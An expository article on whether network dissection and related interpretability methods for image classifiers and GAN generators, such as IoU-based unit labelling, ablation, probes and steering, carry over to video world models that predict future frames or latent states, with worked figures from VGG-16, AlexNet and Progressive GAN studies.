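# Do interpretability methods built for image classifiers work on models that predict future observations?

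## What is being transferred, and to what kind of model

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Network dissection, a well-known method for image classifiers, labels each internal unit with a concept that people recognise, such as "tree" or "airplane", by comparing where in an image the unit is active with where the concept appears. Dynamics models, which many papers call world models, instead predict what comes next from past observations (usually video frames) and sometimes actions. Researchers have started to apply the classifier methods to these models, and they disagree about how much the resulting labels still explain.

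### An airplane unit in two networks

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Several of the categories involve aviation ("airfield", "hangar", "runway"), but no training label is "airplane". Unit 150 still fires on airplanes. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, a learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image. The filter's outputs, laid out by position, form a grid called a feature map.

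Bau and colleagues identified what a unit responds to by comparing the most active part of its feature map with the output of a segmentation network, a separately trained network that labels which pixels belong to which concept. They measured the match by intersection over union, the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Unit 150 scored only 9.0% for "airplane", yet on photographs from another collection, a threshold on that unit alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%).

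So the unit explains part of a decision. Airplanes are good evidence of an airfield, the unit detects them, and later layers can use its signal, though they may not. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a match with a concept does not show that the unit plays that concept's role in the network. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero, leaving the rest of the network alone and seeing what changes. When Bau and colleagues ablated the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" (detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees), accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

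A network that predicts the next frame of a video shot beside a runway might have a unit labeled "airplane". Most of the next frame is the same as the last one, so a network that merely copied its input would get nearly every pixel right, and a unit that marks the airplane's current position would help with the copying. The label would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the predicted airplane is a little further along the runway than the observed one. A unit that explained this would have to carry information about speed or heading as well as presence. Editing it would have to move the predicted airplane and leave the terminal building where it was, and in a model that predicts many steps ahead, the effect would have to last.

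*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a test of this stricter kind on a small model of two colliding objects. The model's internal state consists of 192 numbers. The experimenters change that state once, let the model run for twelve steps without new observations or further correction, and check whether it follows the alternative course they intended.

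### Classifier, generator, dynamics model

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a score for each category. It learns from labels that people supply. The scene network above, for example, learned from 1.8 million labeled photographs.

Bau and colleagues also dissected generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. The generator turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of, say, a kitchen. The training pictures are not annotated. Instead, a second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. A unit's label means something different in a generator than in a classifier. A unit that is active where a lamp shade will appear is part of the computation that draws the lamp shade, and it cannot be detecting the lamp shade because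 the picture does not exist yet.

A dynamics model takes in a sequence of observations and puts out a prediction of the next one, or of some summary of it. Its training signal is the recording itself: the model predicts, the recording continues, and the gap between the two is the error. In the notation of Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, slightly shortened, the model advances an internal state by

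s(t+1) ~ p( s(t+1) | s(1), …, s(t), a(t) )

where a(t) is the action, if there is one, and a decoder g turns the state into a frame, x(t+1) = g(s(t+1)), when somebody needs to see it. The internal state s is the latent state: the vector or grid of numbers in which the model summarises the scene. It may be incomplete or wrong about the world, as Wu and colleagues point out, and in general it is not the same thing as the true state of the scene.

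A dynamics model therefore has an encoder that processes images, as a classifier does, and very often a decoder that produces them, as an image generator does. Between the two is a step that predicts how the scene changes over time. An airplane unit could be in any of these three parts, but only the prediction step has no counterpart in a classifier or an image generator.

In a rollout, the model repeats this step, feeding each prediction back in to produce the next without new observations. (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, reserve the word "imagination" for this and also use "rollout" for runs in which real observations keep arriving.) Errors tend to accumulate. In the experiments in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), rollouts of models that saw only pixels lost accuracy faster than those of models that received the true physical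 variables, and came close to the naive forecast that nothing changes.

### Pixels, tokens and latent states

Dynamics models differ in what they predict, and the difference decides which interpretability methods will even run.

Some models predict pixels. DIAMOND, one of two Atari game models analyzed in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), generates each frame by diffusion, removing noise from a random image step by step. Many large video generators predict a compressed version of the video and then decode it. Wu and colleagues reasonably count these as frame predictors, since they output images.

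Other models translate each frame into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predict the next tokens, much as a language model predicts words. IRIS, which Zhang also studies, turns a 64-by-64-pixel frame into a four-by-four grid of tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 512. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 uses coarser tokens, with a tokenizer that compresses time eightfold and each side of the image sixteenfold. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports that one chunk of these tokens covers 1.07 seconds of video. Wu and colleagues also classify token models as observation prediction, because the tokens decode to video. For labelling units, however, token models are a separate case, because the tokens they predict have no agreed meaning.

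The remaining models predict latent states and do not have to produce images. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) describes DINO-world, which was trained on about 66 million unlabelled videos. The model passes each frame through a frozen image encoder and predicts the encoder's features for the next frame. Its training error is a distance between predicted and actual features, and its predictions cannot be rendered directly as pixels. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, also predicts features.

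"Latent" causes some confusion here because almost every dynamics model, including DIAMOND and IRIS, has a latent state. The division depends on what the model must get right in training.

All three kinds are in use. Wu and colleagues list current applications as producing training data, training and ranking robot policies inside the model, planning, and interactive simulation for people. NVIDIA's DreamDojo turns a robot's motor commands into video of a simulated future, at ten frames per second in its real-time version, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. World Labs says in *Atlas* (2026) that its model generates up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path. For robot control, NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes "world-action models", which engineers make by adapting a pretrained video model to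 output actions. Models that don't generate images are well suited to planning. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, compares candidate actions by their predicted features. Working without images saves computation but, as Wu and colleagues note, makes the forecasts harder to inspect.

### Reading a state and pushing on it

Ablation presupposes that somebody has already picked out a unit. To learn whether a quantity such as the position of a ball is available in a latent state at all, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads the quantity off the network's frozen activations. They usually score it by R-squared:

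R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the constant guess scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Negative scores are common. In the game Breakout, Zhang's linear probes for ball position scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers of DIAMOND, while the probe for horizontal position reached 0.81 at the network's narrowest point.

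A low probe score does not prove that the information is missing, because the score measures only how easily that kind of probe can extract it. A linear probe on the raw pixels of Breakout scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, even though the pixels show the ball. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a small nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

Probes also bear on the airplane problem, where the prediction depends on both position and velocity. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* reports that probes decode position from its models' latent states more accurately than velocity, with errors of 0–7% in most conditions for position and 3–22% for velocity. The models that learned from pixels did clearly worse on velocity.

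Steering, the active counterpart of probing, pushes a model's output toward a concept by adding some amount of a chosen direction, meaning a weighted combination of many units, to the activations. Zhang used the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, as the direction w and replaced the activations h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the push.

### What unit labelling takes for granted

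Dissecting a classifier works because four things are in place, and they are easy to overlook there:

1. a stock of labelled concepts to compare units with;
2. a spatial map for each unit, to lay over the image;
3. units that each carry one concept;
4. an output on which a change can be scored.

A dynamics model may lack any of them.

The most obvious gap is in the concepts. The segmentation network that Bau and colleagues relied on recognises 335 classes of object, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, all of which are visible in a still image. The list doesn't include "moving left", because a single frame can't show it. Researchers can obtain labels for motion when they control the scene. Zhang read the true ball position from the game's memory, and Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, rendered their own videos of a rolling ball,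 so they knew its exact speed and direction. Ordinary street video has no such record. One response is to extract features without labels, for instance with sparse autoencoders, and try to name them afterwards.

Only some designs keep a spatial map of the image. The last layers of the scene classifier have a grid of 14 by 14 positions per unit, and DINO-world keeps a comparable grid of patches. IRIS has 16 cells for the whole screen, each 16 by 16 pixels, so a match with something as small as the ball in Breakout would mean little. A token chunk in Cosmos-Predict1 spans about a second, so an object can move within a single chunk. Recurrent models may have no grid at all. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the random part of the state in DreamerV2, a model that learns to play Atari games, consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. None of these variables corresponds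 to a place on the screen, so they can't be laid over the image as a map.

Even in classifiers, there is no guarantee that each unit carries one concept. Bau and colleagues say their method "relies on the emergence of disentangled, human-interpretable units during training". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that up to 37 units match "airplane" in another classifier, ResNet, and conjectures, without testing it, that removing all of them would do little harm. Nothing about training a dynamics model obviously makes units match concepts more cleanly, and motion is one more thing the network can spread across many units.

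One can measure an intervention's effect on the output by the change in accuracy for a classifier, or by counting tree pixels before and after an ablation for a generated picture. The same count works on a predicted frame, but predicted tokens take more care. Zhang measured how far steering shifted the predicted token probabilities, which shows that the prediction changed but not whether the ball went where the steering direction pointed. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* tests whether a model assigns higher probability to the tokens of a scene with a hidden ball than to those of the same scene without it. Ball tokens are harder to predict than box tokens, which biases the raw comparison toward "no ball", so the result is meaningful only after subtracting a control.

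Models that predict latent states have "no frames to score", as Wu and colleagues put it. Some also lack other outputs that could be examined instead. Challagundla and colleagues, for example, list the image model I-JEPA as having no reward, value or action output. That leaves probing the predicted state or watching a robot act on it, but success at a task can mislead. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reruns a robot planner with its trained predictor replaced by a random, untrained one. On a door-closing task under a snow perturbation, success fell from 28 of 30 attempts to none. Without the perturbation, and with a different encoder, the untrained predictor closed the door in 27 of 30 attempts, against 28 for the trained one. In the unperturbed case, the success rate doesn't measure the quality of the prediction, so a change in it would reveal little about what a unit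 inside the predictor does.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about what to expect inside a dynamics model. One view is that single units represent recognizable concepts outside classifiers too, as the tree and door units that Bau and colleagues found in image generators suggest. A second view is that concepts are directions across many units, which probes can find and steering can test. A third, which Joseph and colleagues base on video encoders, is that a model spreads its representation of motion over so many dimensions that no single label fits any part of it.

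## How network dissection labels the units of an image classifier

The view that single units keep their meaning starts from results on image classifiers, which depend on how network dissection assigns labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method using photographs in which 1,197 concepts were already marked. Bau and colleagues (2020) kept much the same procedure but used a segmentation network to mark the concepts, which can also process images that nobody has annotated.

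### From activations to a label

The experimenters run the network on photographs it was not trained on and record each unit's feature map. They enlarge each coarse map to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring positions.

Next they turn the map into a yes-or-no mask. For each unit, they pool the activations over all photographs and positions and find the threshold that only the highest 1% exceed (the 2017 version kept the highest 0.5%). Pixels above the threshold count as active and the rest as inactive. All units are therefore active on about the same total area, but a unit's active area may be concentrated in a handful of photographs.

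The segmentation network then marks the same photographs for 1,825 candidate concepts. Some of these are rather artificial, since Bau and colleagues also count the top, bottom, left and right half of each object as "parts". For a unit u and a concept c, the score is

IoU(u, c) = (pixels where u is active and c is present) / (pixels where u is active, or c is present, or both)

with both totals taken over the whole set of photographs. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, the concept covers 20,000, and 5,000 pixels belong to both. The two regions together cover 10,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 25,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.20. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score. If even that score is below 4%, the match doesn't count and the unit has no label.

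The threshold limits how high a score can go, so the example's 0.20 is less poor than it sounds. Even if all 10,000 active pixels had fallen on the concept, the IoU would have been only 0.50, because half of the concept would have remained uncovered. Scores for rare concepts are limited because the unit is active on more pixels than the concept covers. A concept that covers 0.1% of all pixels can't score above 0.10 against a unit that is active on 1% of them, even if the unit covers every instance. Scores for "sky" and "airplane" are therefore hard to compare. The reference masks are also rough, because the segmentation network's average IoU is only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials.

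People accept most of the labels that network dissection gives to units in late layers. In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an older scene classifier, AlexNet, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. For the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the network dissection labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the dissection labels. These percentages cover only the units that people had already found interpretable, which included 194 of the 256 units in the last layer.

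### What the units match, and whether units are special

VGG-16, the scene classifier in the 2020 study, has 13 convolutional layers and correctly classifies 53.3% of new photographs into 365 scene categories, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer match 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, about 5% of the list of concepts. Two layers earlier, the units match slightly more parts (25) but far fewer objects (28), so most of the object units appear only at the end. Unit 150, the airplane unit, is one of them. Its IoU of 9.0% is more than twice the cut-off, and it shares its label with at least one other unit.

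The units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether almost any combination of units would match a concept when there were so many to choose from. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%.

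The network's accuracy doesn't depend on this readability. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the journal version of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's later layers on top of rotated and unrotated units. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, barely changed accuracy but clearly reduced the number of concepts matched. These results give no reason to think a network needs readable units to perform well, and a dynamics model could predict accurately without any.

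The rotation test also compares units only with random directions. Directions fitted to a concept, such as concept activation vectors, are a tougher comparison. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work in which fitted combinations of units represented concepts better than single units did.

### Removing units from the network

IoU doesn't involve the network's output, so it can't show whether later layers use a unit. Bau and colleagues therefore ablated units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, without retraining the network to compensate. They ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given scene in the training photographs, then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on held-out photographs.

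The full results for "ski resort", including the removal of the snow, mountain, house and tree units, were as follows.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Telling "ski resort" from other scenes | Naming the scene among all 365 |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
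| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The lost accuracy is evidence that the network uses these units. The experimenters removed only the units' signals and left the photographs and all the network's weights unchanged, so the missing signals must have caused the loss. Removing the 20 ski-resort units doesn't damage the network generally, since it still names scenes almost as well as before. Those 20 units are also nearly enough on their own for recognising ski resorts, although the network can hardly name scenes in general without the other 492.

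The pattern also holds for scenes other than ski resorts. Averaged over all 365 scenes, removing the 20 units most important for a scene lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

The test is less direct evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked up the labels afterwards. The ski-resort decision depends on a unit that matches snow, but the unit might matter because of something else it responds to, such as bright, smooth surfaces. Two further results make the labels more credible. Units important to many scenes tend to match their concepts better than units important to one scene or none. And when the experimenters imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the activity of the snow, mountain,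 house and tree units fell, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were none.

Timo Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets a stricter standard, under which a unit must match the concept and removing the unit must take away the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence from removals unconvincing, citing a 2018 study by the same research group in which class performance dropped by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. The 2020 test, which he does not cite, is considerably stronger evidence, but it supports a claim about groups of 20 units and measures the recognition of scenes. VGG-16 has no output for "snow", so nobody can check directly whether it can no longer recognise snow.

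### How the training task shapes the units

VGG-16 learned from scene labels, whereas dynamics models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the recording itself. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared supervised classifiers with ten self-supervised networks, all based on AlexNet so that architecture would not explain the differences. The self-supervised tasks included adding colour to grey photographs, reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, tracking objects in video, putting video frames in order, estimating the camera's motion and predicting the sound that goes with a frame.

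Training on the labelled scenes produced units that matched the largest number of distinct concepts. The self-supervised networks had many units that matched textures and relatively few that matched objects. On the project's web page, Bau, Zhou and colleagues say that supervised training produces far more interpretable networks than any of the self-supervised tasks. Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve tasks, including filling in missing parts of an image, and reached the same conclusion. They also trained a network to caption photographs, and many of its units matched objects, presumably because captions name objects.

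Among the self-supervised networks, the one trained on sound had some units for people and cars, which make characteristic noises. Textures dominated in the colourisation and tracking networks, and Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising textures may be good enough for those tasks. They hypothesise more generally that "emergent units represent concepts required to solve the primary task."

The hypothesis is plausible, but the support for it is mostly after the fact, since the researchers saw which units had emerged before they explained why the task would need them. One of their examples is that the colourisation network has almost no units for colours, even though it has to produce colours. The network's grey input more easily explains why those units are missing.

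Retraining gives somewhat better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it to recognise scenes, 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed labels. A unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units came to match horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture". The new concept often resembled the old one in shape, texture or colour. But the photographs changed along with the task, so their effects can't be separated.

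If the hypothesis holds, a network trained to predict video frames should have many texture units, as the tracking network did, because textures and edges are enough for much of the copying that frame prediction involves. It should also have some object units, mainly for things that move independently of their background. An airplane, for example, moves as one piece while the terminal behind it stands still, so a network that groups the airplane's pixels together can predict them better. The network should also represent speed and heading.

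The comparison does not test this prediction. Several of its tasks use video, but none requires the network to produce a future frame. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a unit that responds to people, which earlier researchers had found in a video generator trained without labels and which Bau and colleagues mention in their introduction. All the self-supervised networks in the comparison also date from 2017 or before, so the result may not carry over to the much larger self-supervised encoders in current dynamics models.

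The prediction would also be hard to check by dissection because the list has no motion concepts. If a frame predictor devoted half its units to directions of motion, dissection would either leave those units unlabelled or name them after whatever texture overlapped with their activations. A low number of matches could mean that the units carry no clear concepts, or that they carry concepts missing from the list.

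### Units that respond to several things

Network dissection gives a unit one name even when several concepts pass the cut-off. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another scene classifier, that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, and another that responds to both horses and dogs. A white ellipsoid looks like a fuselage, but other units respond to things that have no obvious connection.

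Mu and Andreas proposed a remedy in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They label a unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and choose the formula with the highest IoU. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco found only a small improvement in the last layer of the ResNet18 network, from an average IoU of 0.05 for single concepts to 0.08 for formulas of three concepts. They also warn that longer formulas raise the score artificially. Most of the formulas join concepts by OR, and each added alternative gives the unit another chance to overlap with a concept.

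The chosen formula also may not be the best one. An exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10^14 operations, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), so they keep only the most promising partial formulas at each step and may discard one that would have led to a better formula.

Estimates of how many units mix unrelated concepts depend on the definition used. La Rosa and colleagues cite a figure of 31% from Mu and Andreas, who considered only each unit's highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead sorted the activations of 128 units into five ranges, from weak to strong, and labelled each range separately. About 85% of the units had unrelated labels in at least some ranges. One unit, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. This test is stricter because all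 five labels must be related for a unit to pass, and the researchers judged relatedness by eye, which they call subjective. The other 15% or so passed, which is evidence that some units are consistent over their whole range.

### The threshold, the false alarms and the list of concepts

The five ranges also show how much a label depends on the threshold. The weakest activations mostly received labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label throughout untrained networks, so the method returns these labels when there is nothing to find. The middle ranges received specific labels. In preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues also found that the network uses several ranges in its decisions. If so, a label based on the top 1% of activations describes only part of what a unit contributes.

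Zhou and colleagues had already discussed the problem and defended a strict threshold. With a loose one, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both get the label "brown", although their strongest responses are quite different. That is a good reason to examine the strongest responses first, but the weaker ones are still relevant and could matter a great deal for motion. If a unit's activity rose steadily with speed, a strict threshold would make it look like a detector of only the fastest objects.

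Freiesleben also objects to the 4% cut-off, which he calls surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. The ceiling on IoU partly explains these low values, but the choice of 4% does seem arbitrary. Bau and colleagues defend it in their 2017 paper by pointing out that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units in every network but not the ranking of the networks. That is a fair answer for comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the label on a particular unit.

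In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that researchers had described as object detectors based on network dissection. They measured how often each unit responded to its object (the hit rate) and to other things (the false-alarm rate). Hit rates were low and false-alarm rates were high. They conclude that such networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

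This is compatible with the airplane unit's 85.6% balanced accuracy, because that measure gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, while only two of the 1,000 categories in the collection on which Bau and colleagues tested the unit are airplanes. Suppose the unit's errors split evenly, so that it responds to 85.6% of airplanes and 14.4% of everything else. With one photograph per category, it would produce about 1.7 hits and 144 false alarms, so treating each response as a sighting of an airplane would nearly always be wrong. A later layer could still make good use of the unit by combining it with many others. The label "airplane" is therefore best read as meaning that a response raises the odds that the photograph shows an airplane. This is a weaker claim than calling the unit a detector, but it is enough to explain a contribution to the output.

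The remaining criticism concerns the list of concepts, and the method's inventors largely agree with it. Zhou and colleagues point out that dissection misses concepts that are absent from the list or hard to name, such as "the corner of a room". A unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may score too low on "chair" to get any label. The method also misses groups of units that jointly represent a concept, because it scores units one at a time. *CoSy* (2024) notes that logical formulas still need the same annotated concept masks as the original method and, like it, apply mainly to convolutional units.

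Later methods don't use masks. Lee and colleagues describe CLIP-Dissect, which collects the images that excite a unit most and compares them with 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same space. Another method, MILAN, generates a short description in ordinary language. Both methods cover far more concepts than anyone could outline by hand, and in principle these could include movement. But both describe still images, so a word such as "turning" could match a unit only through how turning things look in a single frame.

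## The view that single units keep their meaning in a network that generates images

Bau (2021) says in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* that removing units from a classifier gives only "circumstantial" evidence about what they represent, because the classifier has no output for a concept such as "snow". A network that generates images allows a more direct test. If a unit represents trees, switching it off should visibly remove trees from the image.

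Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) devised this test for GAN generators in *GAN Dissection*, and Bau and colleagues used it again in the 2020 study that also covered the scene classifier. Both papers examined Progressive GANs, whose generators are a series of convolutional layers. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as 2.21 million photographs of kitchens.

### The unit comes before the picture

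Since a generator's units, unlike a classifier's, are active before the picture exists, they can help to cause it. One can split the generator at any layer and write

r = h(z), x = f(r)

where z is the list of random numbers from which the generator starts, r is the layer's activations and x is the finished picture. The later layers, f, compute the picture from r alone, so r must contain everything there is to know about the picture, including whether it has a tree in it. Bau and colleagues therefore don't ask whether the information is present. They ask how the network arranges it, and in particular whether a few units decide about the tree while the others hardly affect it.

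A generator computes its units before the image, but a unit that matches a concept doesn't necessarily help produce it. Earlier layers could activate a unit wherever other units will produce a tree. That unit would match "tree" very well but contribute nothing to the image, so testing whether a unit has an effect still requires a separate step of intervening on it.

The matching step works much as it does for a classifier, except that the segmentation network marks concepts on the generated picture. The pictures must be realistic enough for that network to segment, and the method can't find a concept that the generator never draws. Bau describes a church generator that draws very few people, although its training photographs contain many. Searching its pictures for a "person" unit would be nearly hopeless. A dynamics model that left small or difficult objects out of its predicted frames would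 have the same problem.

### A threshold for each concept

For classifiers, the experimenters counted a fixed share of each unit's strongest activations as active. In 2018, Bau and colleagues instead chose a separate threshold t for every pair of unit and concept, by maximising the information quality ratio

I(unit above t; concept present) / H(unit above t, concept present)

The joint entropy, H, measures the uncertainty about two yes-or-no values at a pixel: whether the unit is active there and whether the concept is present there. The mutual information, I, is the part of that uncertainty that the two values share. The ratio I/H is 0 if the unit's active area is unrelated to the concept and 1 if each value determines the other.

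Suppose tables cover 20% of all pixels. A strict threshold might select half of the table pixels and nothing else, which gives a ratio of 0.29. A looser one might select all the table pixels plus non-table pixels covering 10% of the picture, which gives 0.39. The method would use the looser threshold, which also has the higher IoU (0.67 against 0.50). With the fixed top 1% threshold, the IoU for tables could not exceed 0.05.

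The flexible threshold makes good matches possible for large objects. In a dining-room generator, unit 65 of layer 3 matches "table" with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit isn't tied to one pattern of pixels. Its score can't be fairly compared with the much lower 0.090 of the classifier's airplane unit, which was measured with the fixed threshold. Bau and colleagues returned to the top 1% threshold for generators in 2020, presumably to treat both kinds of network alike.

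### Objects in the middle layers

Most object units in the scene classifier appeared in the last convolutional layer, but in generators they are most common in the middle layers. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the 2018 work, gives counts for four layers of a living-room generator. A unit counts as matched if its IoU is above 0.05 and its mask is right for more than 75% of pixels.

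| Layer | Units | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 510 (over 99%) |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 267 (52%) |
| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 140 (55%) |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 90 (70%) |

This difference fits the two tasks. A classifier's last layers produce a scene label, for which objects are good evidence, while a generator's last layers produce pixels. The matched units in those generator layers respond mostly to materials, edges and colours. By the same reasoning, a dynamics model that encodes a frame and then decodes a new one could have object units late in the encoder and again early in the decoder. Dissecting only its final layers might miss them.

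Parts outnumber whole objects in layer 4. The same is true of the kitchen generator in the 2020 study, where layer 5 has the largest variety of concepts. Bau and colleagues report 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in that layer. These figures may count kinds of object and part rather than units. Bau charts a layer of a kitchen generator with 14 kinds of object and 33 kinds of part, in which a single kind can have as many as 18 units, so 19 units seem too few to cover all the objects in a layer like that.

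Better generators also had more matched units. In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared a basic bedroom generator with two successive improvements. The number of matched units in layer 4 rose from 167 to 189 to 226, while a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 7.60 to 6.48 to 4.01. This is encouraging for the view, but the comparison covers only three versions of one design, and the number of units matched to whole objects fell from 74 to 55 before rising to 82. It also doesn't show that a generator needs readable units to generate realistic images, since AlexNet classified about as well with far fewer of them.

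### What people called the same units

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels of one layer against people's descriptions. The layer was layer 4 of a network that generates images of living rooms, and it has 512 units. For each unit, five to nine online workers looked at the pictures that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half the answers were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Bau and colleagues call these units interpretable to humans.

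Network dissection gave a confident label (an IoU above 0.05) to 154 of the 201 units. For 104 of them, the label was the same word that people had used. Most of the other labels differed only slightly, such as "painting" where a person had written "picture". A second group of workers then rated the 154 labels, and most raters accepted 149 of them.

The program may well have been right in the five rejected cases, because the workers had seen only the 20 strongest pictures for each unit, while the program used 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in the top 20 but was active mostly on ceilings in the larger sample.

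For each of the other 47 units, people gave a consistent word but the program gave no confident label. In some cases, the concept list had no matching concept. For example, one unit was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation network has no category for those bars.

The acceptance rate is high, but it applies only to units on which people already agreed. They did not agree on the other 311 units, or 61% of the layer. This is probably the same living-room generator as in the table. If so, the program labelled at least 245 units in the layer, and about 90 of those labels belong to units that people could not describe consistently. The check does not show whether those labels are accurate.

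### Forcing units on and off

To find out whether units cause an object to appear, Bau and colleagues interfered with the generator halfway through its work. They picked a set of units U and a set of positions P in the feature maps. Then they produced two altered versions of the same picture:

- In x_off, they set the units in U to zero at the positions in P.
- In x_on, they set the same units at the same positions to k, a list of typical high values for the object in question. For doors, k contains each unit's average activation at places where the generator draws a door.

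All other activations in the layer keep their values, and the later layers run as usual. The segmentation network then processes both pictures. Let s_c(x) be 1 at a position where it finds the concept c in picture x, and 0 elsewhere. The average causal effect of the units on the concept is

δ(U→c) = E[ s_c(x_on) ] − E[ s_c(x_off) ]

where E is the average over many random pictures and positions. To make rare and common concepts comparable, the experimenters divide by the concept's normal frequency. If doors normally cover 2% of the tested positions, 5% with the units on and 1% with them off, the effect is 4 percentage points, or 2 after the division.

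This measure improves on IoU because a unit that is active where trees appear but doesn't help generate them would score zero. It still counts anything the segmentation network labels as a tree.

### Searching for a small set

Testing single units isn't enough, because Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several at once. Testing every possible set is out of the question, since there are about 4 × 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from 512. The 2018 paper therefore replaces the choice of units with a list of weights α, one per unit, each between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, a weight of 1 forces it completely, and values in between force it partly:

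off: (1 − α) · r

on: α · k + (1 − α) · r

Because the weights can change gradually, the experimenters can improve them step by step with the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. They look for the α that minimises

−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The search starts from weights proportional to each unit's IoU with the concept and tests random pictures and positions. Because doors are rare and most positions in the sky give no information about them, half of the tested positions already have a door, and the other half would get one if every unit in the layer were set to its door value. Finally, the experimenters keep only the 20 units with the largest weights.

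The experimenters chose 20 units so that they could compare objects and generators on equal terms, not because they had measured how many units are needed to generate a door. The choice of units depends on the concept and the generator but not on the picture, so the same 20 have to work in every church image.

### Trees, windows and doors

In 2020, Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU alone, without the search. They removed the 20 units in layer 4 of a church generator with the highest IoU for "tree", which made up 4% of the layer. This cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, averaged over 10,000 random pictures, and left the buildings unchanged.

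The altered picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building and that removing the tree revealed it. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that later layers filled the gap with a plausible wall, just as they fill in everything else, without any earlier layer having represented that wall. The removal takes place in layer 4, and about ten more layers run after it.

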